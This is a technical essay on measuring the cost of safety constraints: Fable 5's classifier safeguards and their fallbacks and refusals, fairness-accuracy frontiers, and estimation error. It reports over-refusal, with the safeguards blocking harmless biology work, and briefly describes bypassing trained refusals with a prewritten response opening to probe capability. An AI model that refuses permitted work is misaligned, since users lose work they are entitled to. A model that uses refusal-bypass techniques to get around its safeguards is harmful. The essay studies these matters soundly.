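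On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranks second if Opus 4.8's answers to blocked questions count, and 94th if they don't. Both scores are correct, and together they bound what users lost. Opus 4.8 correctly answered blocked questions that made up 37.6% of the test, so a user without it lost at least 37.6 points. A user with it scored 93.2% and lost at most 6.8 points, since a perfect score is 100%. On this test, the loss depends far more on whether the user has a good substitute than on how often the classifiers fire.

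This loss barely shows in the overall index. If one user in 170 loses 37.6 points and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is 0.22 points. A buyer who reads only the index would conclude that the safeguards cause almost no loss, which is true for most buyers but badly wrong for a chemist.

The substitute helped less on SRE Bench. Of the 262 tasks, 195 involved a fallback, and the percentages imply that 32 of those (16%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the other 67 (42%) by itself. The tasks that involved a fallback may have been harder, so the 26-point difference can't be used to estimate how much the safeguards reduced performance.

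Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, allows a rough correction for difficulty. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks to Opus 4.8, which passed 17.6% of them. On the other tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The diverted tasks were therefore probably no harder than the rest, at least for Opus. If Fable would have kept its 7-point lead on the diverted tasks, the safeguards lowered its overall pass rate by about 2.5 points. This is a guess, because Fable didn't finish those tasks itself, and it had done part of the work on some of them before the switch.

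Other testers published only one kind of score. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index, found that Fable 5 fell back to a substitute model on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It counted the substitute's answers as Fable's, and Fable came first with 64.9. This blended score is useful to customers who leave the substitute on, but it doesn't measure how well Fable performs alone.

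Anthropic has used both methods of scoring interrupted tasks in the same table. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero wherever the safeguards intervened, while Opus finished the interrupted tasks for Fable 5.1, according to a note in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and some of that rise may come from the change in scoring.

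Testers can avoid this confusion by recording which model gave each answer. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, records a switch between models in a separate log, which testers have to check. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, now records the model automatically, according to its documentation.

### Who loses most

A change to Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026 shows how narrow the losses can be. Anthropic suspended the model soon after its June launch and restored it in July with an added cybersecurity classifier. paddo reports that an outside test found the weights unchanged. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, tested the model before and after the change and gives the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

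| Type of work | June launch | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the records of running software | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Professional services, such as consulting or law | 43.6% | 43.3% |

This comparison measures the loss more directly than the Vals AI scores do, because Mercor had the stronger model's scores on the same tasks from before the new classifier blocked them. It measures only the loss added by the new classifier, since the June version already had safeguards. On debugging, the score fell 19 points even though Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. The re-released model still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points on the two kinds of software work combined, so most programmers would have done better to keep using the re-released model.

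LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 through its own benchmarks on the day the model was released, in 10,552 attempts. On one benchmark of drug-development tasks, the model answered 7 out of 100. It refused all of the company's long tasks. Some of the refused work had no obvious danger, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. The model did write data-processing code, and it never refused a task about a standard laboratory animal, such as a mouse or a zebrafish.

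When Fable did answer, LatchBio thought it reasoned better than Opus 5 but could not quantify the improvement. The few tasks Fable completed were not a representative sample of the benchmark, so a comparison of average scores would have reflected both the models' abilities and the difficulty of the tasks the safeguards allowed.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically once it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these refusals, it had already opened a common type of biological data file. LatchBio recommends switching on a substitute model so that users don't lose this work. The refusal rate also depended on the software that ran the agent. On the same tasks from one benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of the time under a program called Pi and 16.8% under Claude Code.

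### Why a trigger rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a trigger rate, the share of all sessions in which a classifier fires. To calculate a false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions in which a classifier fires, someone has to decide which sessions were harmless.

Suppose there are 10,000 sessions, of which 150 are attempts at misuse. The classifiers fire in 400 sessions and catch 100 of the attempts. The trigger rate is 4%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many triggers are false alarms or which sessions they occur in. In this example, 300 of the 400 triggers are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is 300 out of 9,850 harmless sessions, or about 3%. If 500 of the harmless sessions are about biology and 250 of the false alarms occur in them, the false-positive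 rate is 50% for harmless biology sessions and about 0.5% for all other harmless sessions.

The false-positive rate also depends on which blocked requests count as mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a range from clearly harmful to clearly harmless content. Dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, fall in between, as does a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic designed the classifiers to block dual-use requests, including many in virology, toxicology and molecular design. It counts a blocked request as a false positive if it falls in the safety margin, but not if it is dual-use. A scientist developing a vaccine may therefore have every request blocked without any of them counting as a false positive.

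That announcement, from August 2026, reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A few weeks later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company said its new safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure covers all biology triggers and the second only some of the harmless ones. The two groups could still be nearly the same, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and most people who ask a chatbot about biology want something like an explanation of a lab result. But a relative reduction doesn't give the rate that remains. If the old classifier fired on 90% of harmless biology questions, the new one would still fire on 13.5% after an 85% reduction.

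The complaints had been about ordinary use as well as research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks. Anthropic meant the update for these users and acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development. LatchBio ran its tests more than three weeks after the update.

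A safeguard may trigger less often because its classifier is more accurate or because its rule is looser. A more accurate classifier blocks fewer harmless requests while stopping the same amount of misuse, which moves the system closer to the trade-off frontier, while a looser rule moves it along the frontier by permitting something it used to block. Anthropic's cybersecurity update for Fable 5.1 included both a more accurate classifier and a looser rule. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic had decided to let Fable look for vulnerabilities in software. We can't tell how much the classifier improved without knowing how much of the reduction came from that decision.

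### Computing power, delay and stored data

The best-known measurements of how classifiers affect refusals and compute come from two Anthropic papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the safeguards increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), they had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of the team's baseline classifier.

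Most of that saving comes from checking in stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. If the first adds 0.5% to the compute for an exchange, the second adds 24%, and 2% of exchanges reach the second, the average addition is 0.5% + 0.02 × 24%, or about 1%.

Neither refusal rate is directly comparable with the much higher figure for Fable 5, which is 5% of sessions. Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, while Fable's cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity. A session can also contain many requests, each of which gives a classifier a chance to fire. If it fires independently on 0.05% of requests, it will fire at least once in 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests.

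Users don't pay a separate charge for the compute that runs the classifiers. Franzen lists the same prices for Fable and Mythos, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for version 5.2. Anthropic spreads the cost of the classifiers over all its customers or takes it out of its margin.

Cruder safeguards can reduce delay while increasing the other losses. Anthropic says that it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and that waiting for a more precise one would have taken weeks or months. Leike counted late release as part of the alignment tax, and by that measure the crude safeguards saved most users time but made the model less useful to biologists. The public was never offered Fable without safeguards, so the practical alternative for an ordinary customer in September 2026 was Opus 5, which scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench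 4.0, 3.5 points below Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on.

Along with Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, to help it detect misuse. ARC Prize Foundation, whose abstract reasoning test uses secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation under that condition. For version 5.1, Anthropic dropped the requirement for eligible customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud.

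## Does a measured cost come from the problem or from the method?

Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a difference in their scores can't come from one having a better underlying model. Researchers usually compare models that also differ in training method, tuning and computing time, and any of these can change the score by more than the constraint does. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found a way to remove some of the most misleading of these differences when comparing fair classification methods. A simple method from 2016 then did at least as well as every alternative they tested.

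### Eleven thousand models

That method is postprocessing with group thresholds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) applied to equalized odds. Hundreds of later papers proposed more elaborate methods and reported better results.

Cruz and Hardt tested these claims with four ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They paired these algorithms with five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that build the constraint into training. Not every method works with every algorithm, so there were 16 pairs. For each pair, and for each algorithm alone, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset.

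Five of the six datasets came from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and tasks such as predicting income or employment. Cruz and Hardt ran the experiment twice on each of these, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. They trained the remaining 1,000 of their 11,000 models on the sixth dataset, a medical survey with about 49,000 records. They measured violation as the largest gap between any two groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate.

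On each dataset, the two researchers then picked the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and set group thresholds on its scores for each tolerated level of violation, in steps of one point. On fresh test data, the resulting curve matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level, within the margin of error. Hardt helped invent postprocessing and so has a stake in this result, but they released their code and results for every model.

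### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt think earlier papers underrated postprocessing partly because they compared methods built on different base models. For example, a new fairness method that uses gradient boosting may beat a postprocessed logistic regression simply because gradient boosting predicts better.

The other error was to compare methods at different tolerances. Researchers usually made postprocessing equalise the error rates exactly, while methods that build the constraint into training tend to leave a gap. Closing the last few points of a gap often reduces accuracy the most, so postprocessing lost more accuracy partly because it removed more of the disparity.

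Exact equality is also especially difficult under equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true-positive and false-positive rates. As a group's threshold moves, these two rates trace a curve, which differs between groups. A bank therefore needs a pair of rates that it can reach in every group. Groups whose repayment is easier to predict must give up that advantage, which may mean randomising some decisions about them. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that finds the best decisions for any tolerance. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points made randomising unnecessary.

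### Unprocessing

Suppose model A is the most accurate, and model B, trained with a fairness method, is less accurate but has a smaller violation. Neither wins on both measures, so the raw results don't show whether B's method is any good. Unprocessing makes them comparable:

1. Keep B's scores but drop the fairness constraint, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. Call the result B*.
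2. Compare B* with A. Neither now has a constraint, so any difference in accuracy comes from the quality of their scores.
3. Set group thresholds on A's scores that bring its violation down to B's level, and compare the accuracy of the two models there.
4. Repeat the comparison at other tolerances, using thresholds on both models' scores.

Suppose A is 82% accurate with a violation of 30 points, and B is 78% accurate with a violation of 5. The constraint seems to reduce accuracy by 4 points. If B* is 80% accurate, 2 of those points come from B's poorer scores. If A also reaches 80% at a violation of 5 points, the bank can meet the limit by giving up 2 points of accuracy instead of 4.

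When Cruz and Hardt did this with two real models on the income data, A was more accurate than B*, and A's curve was also better after they applied the constraint to both. Unprocessing hardly changed the ordinary models, whose scores tend to be calibrated in every group, so a single threshold already suits everyone. But it gave the models trained with a fairness constraint similar accuracy and similar violations to the ordinary ones. The two kinds of training had produced largely interchangeable scores, and the models differed mostly in their thresholds.

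### When the constrained model is more accurate

Some models trained with a fairness method were more accurate on test data than any ordinary gradient-boosting model. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing also came from a fairness method. The ordinary models must therefore have fallen short of their best possible score.

Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be the reason. One of the fairness methods trains a series of models and combines them, and it took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting. With the same computing time, a developer could have tried many more settings for the ordinary model. Cruz and Hardt also mention research suggesting that fairness constraints can help when some labels are wrong or when the test data differ from the training data.

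But computing time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On two of those three datasets, the winning model used a method that only adjusts the data beforehand and adds comparatively little time. Chance may also have contributed, because 250 of the 300 gradient-boosting models on each dataset used a fairness method. Even if the methods made no difference to the quality of the scores, one of those 250 would win five times out of six.

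### Where postprocessing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which postprocessing does no better than guessing. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Membership of group 1 predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, a good savings record does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model trained only to minimize mistakes ignores savings, because whenever the two predictors disagree, group membership is more likely to be right. It therefore approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

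Its decisions now contain no information beyond group membership. The only way to equalise error rates using them is to treat everyone alike, which is 50% accurate. A rule based on savings alone is 90% accurate and satisfies equalized odds exactly. Postprocessing therefore makes the constraint appear to reduce accuracy by 45 points, when the constraint requires a reduction of at most 5.

The problem disappears if the model reports probabilities. In group 1, applicants with good savings have a 99% chance of repaying and the rest have 68%. In group 0, the chances are 32% and under 1%. A threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 reproduces the savings rule. But in another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, the developer restricts the model to a few inputs, so the model drops the savings record during training and no threshold can recover it.

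Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, reconcile these examples with Cruz and Hardt's results. Postprocessing gives the best fair classifier when the scores equal the true probabilities, and scores from gradient boosting on large tables probably come close. Errors in the scores do more damage when the tolerance for fairness violations is small. A steep drop in accuracy near zero violation may therefore come partly from the model, not only from the data.

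Cruz and Hardt's evidence covers only tabular data, equalized odds and fairness methods with ready-made software. The medical dataset was much smaller than the others and gave noisy results. In the runs with only two groups, the best unconstrained model violated equalized odds by less than 10 points on four of the five census datasets and by less than 1 point on two, so those runs were an easier test of the methods. Some decision-makers, such as American lenders, also can't safely use group thresholds.

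Later studies mostly support the main finding. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that group thresholds gave a better frontier than a method that builds the constraint into training, using a dataset on adults' incomes. The trained model could not see the sensitive attribute but had learned to imitate group-specific thresholds from the other inputs. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that postprocessing also gave the best trade-offs on synthetic data generated to protect privacy, although one of the three postprocessing methods it tested was erratic.

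There is less evidence for images. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024) tested networks trained on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. Given the same fairness penalty, a postprocessing method and one that applies the penalty during training had comparable trade-offs. Combining the two approaches does not seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination generally performed between the two on tabular data.

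### Neural networks with several objectives

Researchers have had a similar dispute about neural networks that learn several tasks at once. The ordinary approach is scalarisation, which minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' errors. Specialised optimisers instead adjust updates when tasks conflict. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of one task's update that works against another's, much as SAVeR² does for safety and reasoning. The papers that introduced these optimisers usually reported better results than with scalarisation.

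Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, trained models on the plain sum of the task losses, with every task weighted equally, and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialised multi-task optimiser consistently did better than this on three image datasets or on a set of simulated robot tasks. With 50 robot tasks, one run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other specialised optimisers each took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers helped in earlier papers mainly by reducing overfitting, which simpler techniques also do.

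Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced the whole frontier by training small models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. They then trained models with five specialised optimisers, using the same batch size and number of steps. All five landed on the scalarisation curve. Computing a separate update for each task also cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that computing time to train a model with four times as many layers improved the whole frontier.

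They blame many of the earlier claims on poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only three widely spaced learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Shifting those three values changed the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the same setting with different random seeds. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore does not show that a small gain is real. On one dataset of faces, different papers reported error rates from 8.7% to 10.0% for ordinary scalarisation. In one of those papers, the new optimiser beat scalarisation by 0.2 points.

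Hu, Xian and colleagues later qualified these findings in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023). They proved that for linear networks too small to fit every task, there are generally compromises that no set of weights can reach. In an experiment with three tasks, they tried 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks. Two specialised optimisers found more balanced solutions. This is the dented-frontier problem, and randomising between models solves it here too. Hu and colleagues do not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments, but say existing theory doesn't explain why scalarisation worked so well in them.

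*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) used harder problems. The table gives the average change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping handwritten digits, two tasks | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
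| Molecules, eleven properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the specialised optimisers, so Kurin and colleagues' conclusion holds only for easier problems. Well-chosen weights did almost as well as the optimisers, as Xin and colleagues would expect. But Gama and Grassi got those weights by running a specialised optimiser first and averaging the weights it used. On the molecules, one set of weights obtained this way gave results from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) likewise concludes that scalarisation performs well in practice and that the main unsolved problem is finding good weights efficiently.

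For language models, some recent papers again report gains over simple baselines. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changed the weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity during training, and got a better frontier than with several fixed weightings. The weight on conciseness soon settled at about 0.2. Gama and Grassi's check, training again with the final weights fixed from the start, would show whether changing them mattered. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports better trade-offs from resolving conflicts between updates, for example between helpfulness and harmlessness. These gains may be real, but earlier claims for specialised optimisers looked equally good until someone tuned the baseline properly.

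### Checking a claimed cost

The measured cost of a constraint is too high when the method for imposing it is poor, and too low when the unconstrained baseline is poor. Readers of a claimed cost can check whether the researchers kept the following the same.

| Keep the same | Common mistake | Effect on the measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Building the constrained model on a weaker algorithm | Too high |
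| Tuning budget | Tuning the constrained model and leaving the baseline at its default settings | Too low |
| Compute | Training the constrained model for longer | Too low |
| Level of constraint | Holding one method to a stricter limit than its rival | Too high for that method relative to its rival |

Tuning methods equally means tuning each one separately. Ganesh and Cheng (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found that most bias-mitigation methods perform comparably when tuned this way, and that a single shared setting can unfairly favour some of them. For image models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while the number of layers and the batch size mattered less. A paper that never tuned its baseline's learning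 rate has probably not found the best unconstrained score.

Every comparison should include a simple method, such as group thresholds for a classifier or a fixed penalty for a robot. If the simple method meets the same limit with a smaller loss than an elaborate one, the constraint did not cause the difference. The wide spread of rewards in the SafeQIL experiment and the falling safety tax on reasoning models suggest that the method can account for much of a measured loss.

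Researchers should also compare whole curves. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiment, three optimisers were on the same frontier, but their ranking changed with how heavily French and Chinese were weighted. A test at only one weighting would have made one optimiser look better than the others. Even a carefully matched curve shows only what a particular training procedure reached, and the population frontier may be higher.

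### Applying the checks to language models

Most of these checks work for language models. Researchers can start both training runs from the same model and give the unconstrained run as many updates on ordinary data, a control that the SAVeR² experiments lacked. They can also tune both with equal effort, unlike in the comparison of OPSA with ThinkSafe. To match the level of constraint, they need to measure both the share of harmful requests a model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses, because a model that refuses everything does well on the first.

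Drawing a whole curve takes a lot of compute, but *SURF* (2026) shows how to do it fairly. Its language-model experiment trains summarisation models with six different weightings of two objectives, each for the same number of passes through the data. It compares weightings that its method chooses with evenly spaced ones, and uses the same two end models in both curves. A baseline that needs much less compute makes the models in between by averaging the small sets of parameters that training added to the two end models.

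Unprocessing cannot be applied to refusals trained into a chatbot. A classifier's fairness can depend on a few thresholds applied to its scores, which anyone can change. A chatbot has no such threshold for refusals, because training changes the weights that also produce its other answers. An exact equivalent of unprocessing exists only for safeguards outside the model, which a developer can switch off, as Anthropic does for Mythos.

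For refusals learned in training, the nearest substitute is to bypass the refusal and check whether the model still has the ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's coding test did this with a prewritten opening. This works only if the refusal comes at the start of the response.

Averaging the weights from before and after training is another partial substitute. Using only the original weights restores the original model, which can't show what the training damaged. But if a mixture of the two sets is as safe as the fully trained model and reasons better, at least part of the measured loss came from the training run and was avoidable. None of these substitutes produces the best unconstrained model, so an accurate estimate still needs a second training run with the same effort and no safety objective.

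## How precisely can a trade-off curve be estimated?

Even when two training runs are identical except for a constraint, comparing them gives only an estimate of how much the constraint reduces performance, because researchers test models on a limited number of people or tasks. Fairness gaps are especially hard to measure precisely because a gap is the difference between two rates, each calculated from only part of the data.

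Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each of two groups, and the bank tests it on 200 such applicants per group. The standard error of each group's true-positive rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. The standard error of the gap between the groups is √2 times that, or 4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction. The bank can't tell whether the gap is within a tolerance of 5 points. Reducing the gap's standard error to 1 point requires sixteen times as many applicants, or 3,200 who would repay in each group.

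Sampling error also makes fair models look unfair. Researchers usually report the absolute value of the gap, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Here the true gap is zero, but the measured gap would average 3.2 points. A plotted curve would appear to level off near 3.2 points, however strictly the bank imposed the constraint.

### Choosing the best-looking model

Choosing the model with the highest measured accuracy adds another error. Suppose a researcher trains 50 equally good models and measures each one's accuracy with a standard error of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measurement is on average about 2.25 standard errors, or 1.1 points, too high. Testing every model on the same people makes the models' errors more alike, and a correlation of 0.75 cuts the excess by about half. A researcher who compares the best of 50 constrained models with a single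 unconstrained one will still underestimate how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

The same thing happens to whole curves. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2021) train neural networks with many different weights on accuracy and fairness, for several splits of the data. They plot each network's test results and keep only the undominated points, which no other network matches or beats on both measures. Each remaining point is there partly by luck. If 50 identical models had independent errors in accuracy and fairness violation, about 4.5 of them would be undominated on average. These would run from accurate and unfair to inaccurate and fair, so they would look like a trade-off curve.

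This flaw is in the final step, not in how Wei and Niethammer train the networks. Their training method minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead of their sum, so it can reach dents in the frontier that a weighted sum misses. In the earlier dented example, where the best score at limit b is b², the shortfalls are 1 − b² in score and b in violation. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, both weighted shortfalls equal 0.3 at b = 0.5. Moving either way makes one of them larger, so the method selects this compromise, which no weighted sum could select.

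Researchers can avoid selection error by choosing models on one sample and reporting their results on another, because the luck that helped a model get chosen doesn't carry over to the second sample. They should measure both the score and the constraint violation again, since a model chosen for having a measured gap just under 5 points will often exceed 5 on new data. They should also report every chosen model, even if one now dominates another, because dropping models based on their second-sample results brings the error back.

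### One network for every weight

Taufiq and colleagues trace a curve without training a separate model for each point. Their network takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, and they vary λ at random during training so the network learns to minimise the combined loss at every weight. After training, the user changes λ and measures the accuracy and violation at each value. Training the network took about 105 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for each of 40 separate models.

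Held-out data can be used to bound the smallest violation that any network in the class could achieve at a given accuracy. The margin of error for accuracy can be calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) for n people and an error probability of α. For 5,000 people and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 percentage points.

Suppose that at one value of λ the network has 82% accuracy and a violation of 6 points, with margins of 2 and 3 points respectively. The bank can then be confident that the network has at least 80% accuracy and a violation of at most 9 points. The smallest possible violation with at least 80% accuracy is therefore at most 9 points, even if the researchers trained the network badly.

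The lower limit is harder to establish, because another network might do much better. At 84% accuracy, the smallest possible violation is at least 3 points minus Δ, where Δ is the gap between the network's violation and the smallest possible at the same accuracy. Δ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training two ordinary models at random weights. If either has a better trade-off than the network, they lower the limit by the largest difference. Otherwise, they set Δ to zero. This method can miss a weakness that all the models share.

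They tested the method on twelve curves from data on incomes, reoffending, photographs of faces and online comments. The two extra models moved the lower limit on only two curves, and almost no results from other fairness methods fell below it. For one method, 45% of results lay above the upper limit, meaning they were worse than necessary, compared with 2% for separate models trained with the same loss. The 95% confidence applies to one setting of λ at a time, and both limits apply only to a single class of model.

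### The frontier as the edge of a convex set

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) estimate the population frontier across all decision rules. They plot each rule by its error rates in two groups. One rule improves on another if neither group's error rate nor the gap between the two rates is larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The frontier consists of the points that no rule improves on.

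Since a decision-maker can randomise between rules, the achievable points form a convex set. The support function describes the whole outline of such a set by giving the position of a straight line pressed against it from each direction. On the side facing low error, each direction corresponds to a pair of weights on the two groups' errors. The best rule for those weights gives each person the decision with the lower expected weighted error. The researchers therefore estimate the expected error of each decision from people's characteristics, pick the better decision for each person and average the results.

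Liu and Molinari prove that in large samples the errors in this estimate approach a joint normal distribution across all directions, which lets them test claims about the frontier. Suppose a lender's model has error rates of 20% and 26% for two groups. A less discriminatory alternative must have rates no higher than these and a gap no larger than 6 points. If the model is on the frontier, a straight line separates the pairs of error rates that meet these conditions from the achievable set. If the data rule out every such line, an alternative exists.

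Another test concerns banning group membership as an input. A ban makes every point on the frontier worse if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule, meaning the rule that minimizes that group's error without using membership. Liu and Molinari also estimate how far an existing algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier.

The method rests on demanding assumptions. It requires that few people are close to the borderline between decisions, and discrete inputs, such as a count of past loans, need a little added noise. Expected error must also vary very smoothly with the inputs. With ten inputs, the regression used in the 2024 draft requires it to be differentiable at least 15 times, though other estimators are possible under different conditions. The guarantees are for large samples, and the draft doesn't apply the method to real data, so it is unclear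 how large a sample a lender would need.

### How limited data move the frontier

A developer who knows which point on the frontier to aim for may still fail to reach it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this problem when one linear model must serve two groups, red and blue. The developer minimises λ times the red group's average squared error plus (1 − λ) times the blue group's.

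Suppose there is one input, equally spread in both groups, and the ideal slope is 1 for the red group and 3 for the blue group. With equal weights, the best shared slope is 2. If limited data give 2.1 instead, the red group's average squared error rises by 0.21 and the blue group's falls by 0.19, so the weighted average rises by only 0.01. Because the weighted average is flat near its minimum and the group errors are not, the same data can give a precise estimate of the overall loss but a poor estimate of how it is divided between the groups.

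Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that covers every λ at once. With high probability, the distance between the two group errors a fitted model achieves and the two it was aiming for is at most

C × Σ (√(k/n) + k/n), with k = d + ln(8/δ),

where the sum is over the two groups, n is a group's sample size, d is the number of inputs and δ is the permitted chance of failure, apart from a small extra term. The developer can choose λ after seeing the whole curve and the bound still holds.

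The error bound depends most on the size of the smaller group. With 20 inputs, δ at 5%, 5,000 red records and 500 blue ones, adding 5,000 red records would shrink the bound by 7%, while adding 500 blue ones would shrink it by 26%. But C depends on unknown features of the population, so the formula shows how fast the error falls but can't be used to draw an error band.

The best way to divide a data-collection budget between groups depends on what the developer already knows. A lender with many applications but few repayment records may know how the inputs are distributed in each group, in which case it should collect more outcomes from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied inputs. If the lender doesn't know those distributions and the groups need very different models, samples of nearly equal size are better. These results assume that the linear model is correct, although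 Fallah and colleagues derive similar approximations for logistic regression.

### The lowest possible error from probabilities alone

Sharma and colleagues need only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability of a positive outcome. They don't use inputs or a trained classifier. Without a constraint, the best rule makes a mistake on a person with soft label c with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. For three people with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the lowest possible error rate is therefore (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 23%.

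With a fairness constraint, the best rule uses the group thresholds derived earlier. For demographic parity, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the people at random into two samples.
2. Estimate the group sizes from the first sample and calculate the thresholds for some λ.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second sample. Average the chance of a mistake and measure the gap in approval rates.
4. Raise λ if the gap is too large or lower it if the gap is smaller than necessary, then repeat.

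The paper's formula requires about 860,000 people in the second sample alone to ensure, with 95% probability, that the estimated error rate is within 1 percentage point of the truth. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual errors will usually be much smaller. The first sample has to grow with λ², so stricter limits need more data.

In tests on synthetic, image and income data, the estimated error was lower than that of every competing method except one, which optimises a different lower bound. An accurate estimate of the best possible error should give this result, but the result doesn't prove the estimate is accurate, because an estimate that is too low would also be lower than the other methods' errors.

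If the soft labels are wrong, the estimated lowest error could easily be too low. For example, if everyone's true probability is 70% and the labels put it at 90%, the method gives a lowest error of 10% instead of 30%. The labels for the income data came from a logistic regression, so the result depends on how good that regression was. Labels that are correct on average but ignore useful information make the estimate too high, because a model with that information could do better. The sample-size guarantees don't cover either problem.

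### Bands for a whole curve

When 20 independent points on a curve each have a 95% interval, all 20 intervals contain the true values only 36% of the time. The simplest correction is to use 99.75% intervals, which are about 54% wider and give at least 95% confidence in the whole set. Sharma and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind for a grid of weights fixed in advance. In their usual search, they pick each weight λ after looking at the data, so their guarantees don't yet cover the resulting curve.

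A narrower band is often possible because neighbouring points on the curve depend on the same people, which makes their errors similar. The researcher resamples the people many times, each time recalculating the curve and recording its largest deviation from the original, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations then replaces the usual 1.96 at every point.

A frontier's shape can be used to bound it between the points where it was estimated. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), an econometrics paper, constructs a band on a grid and extends it using the fact that its curve moves in only one direction. The same method works for the best score at each tolerance, because that score can't fall as the tolerance loosens. A lower limit at a tolerance of 4 points also holds at 4.5, as does an upper limit at 5 points.

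*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) derives bands for another curve, the trade-off between two kinds of error in telling probability distributions apart. Its upper band needs no assumptions about the distributions, but its lower band is valid only if the tests considered include the best ones. Taufiq and colleagues had the same difficulty with their lower limit, because a trained model can prove that a point is reachable, but training more models can't rule out a better one.

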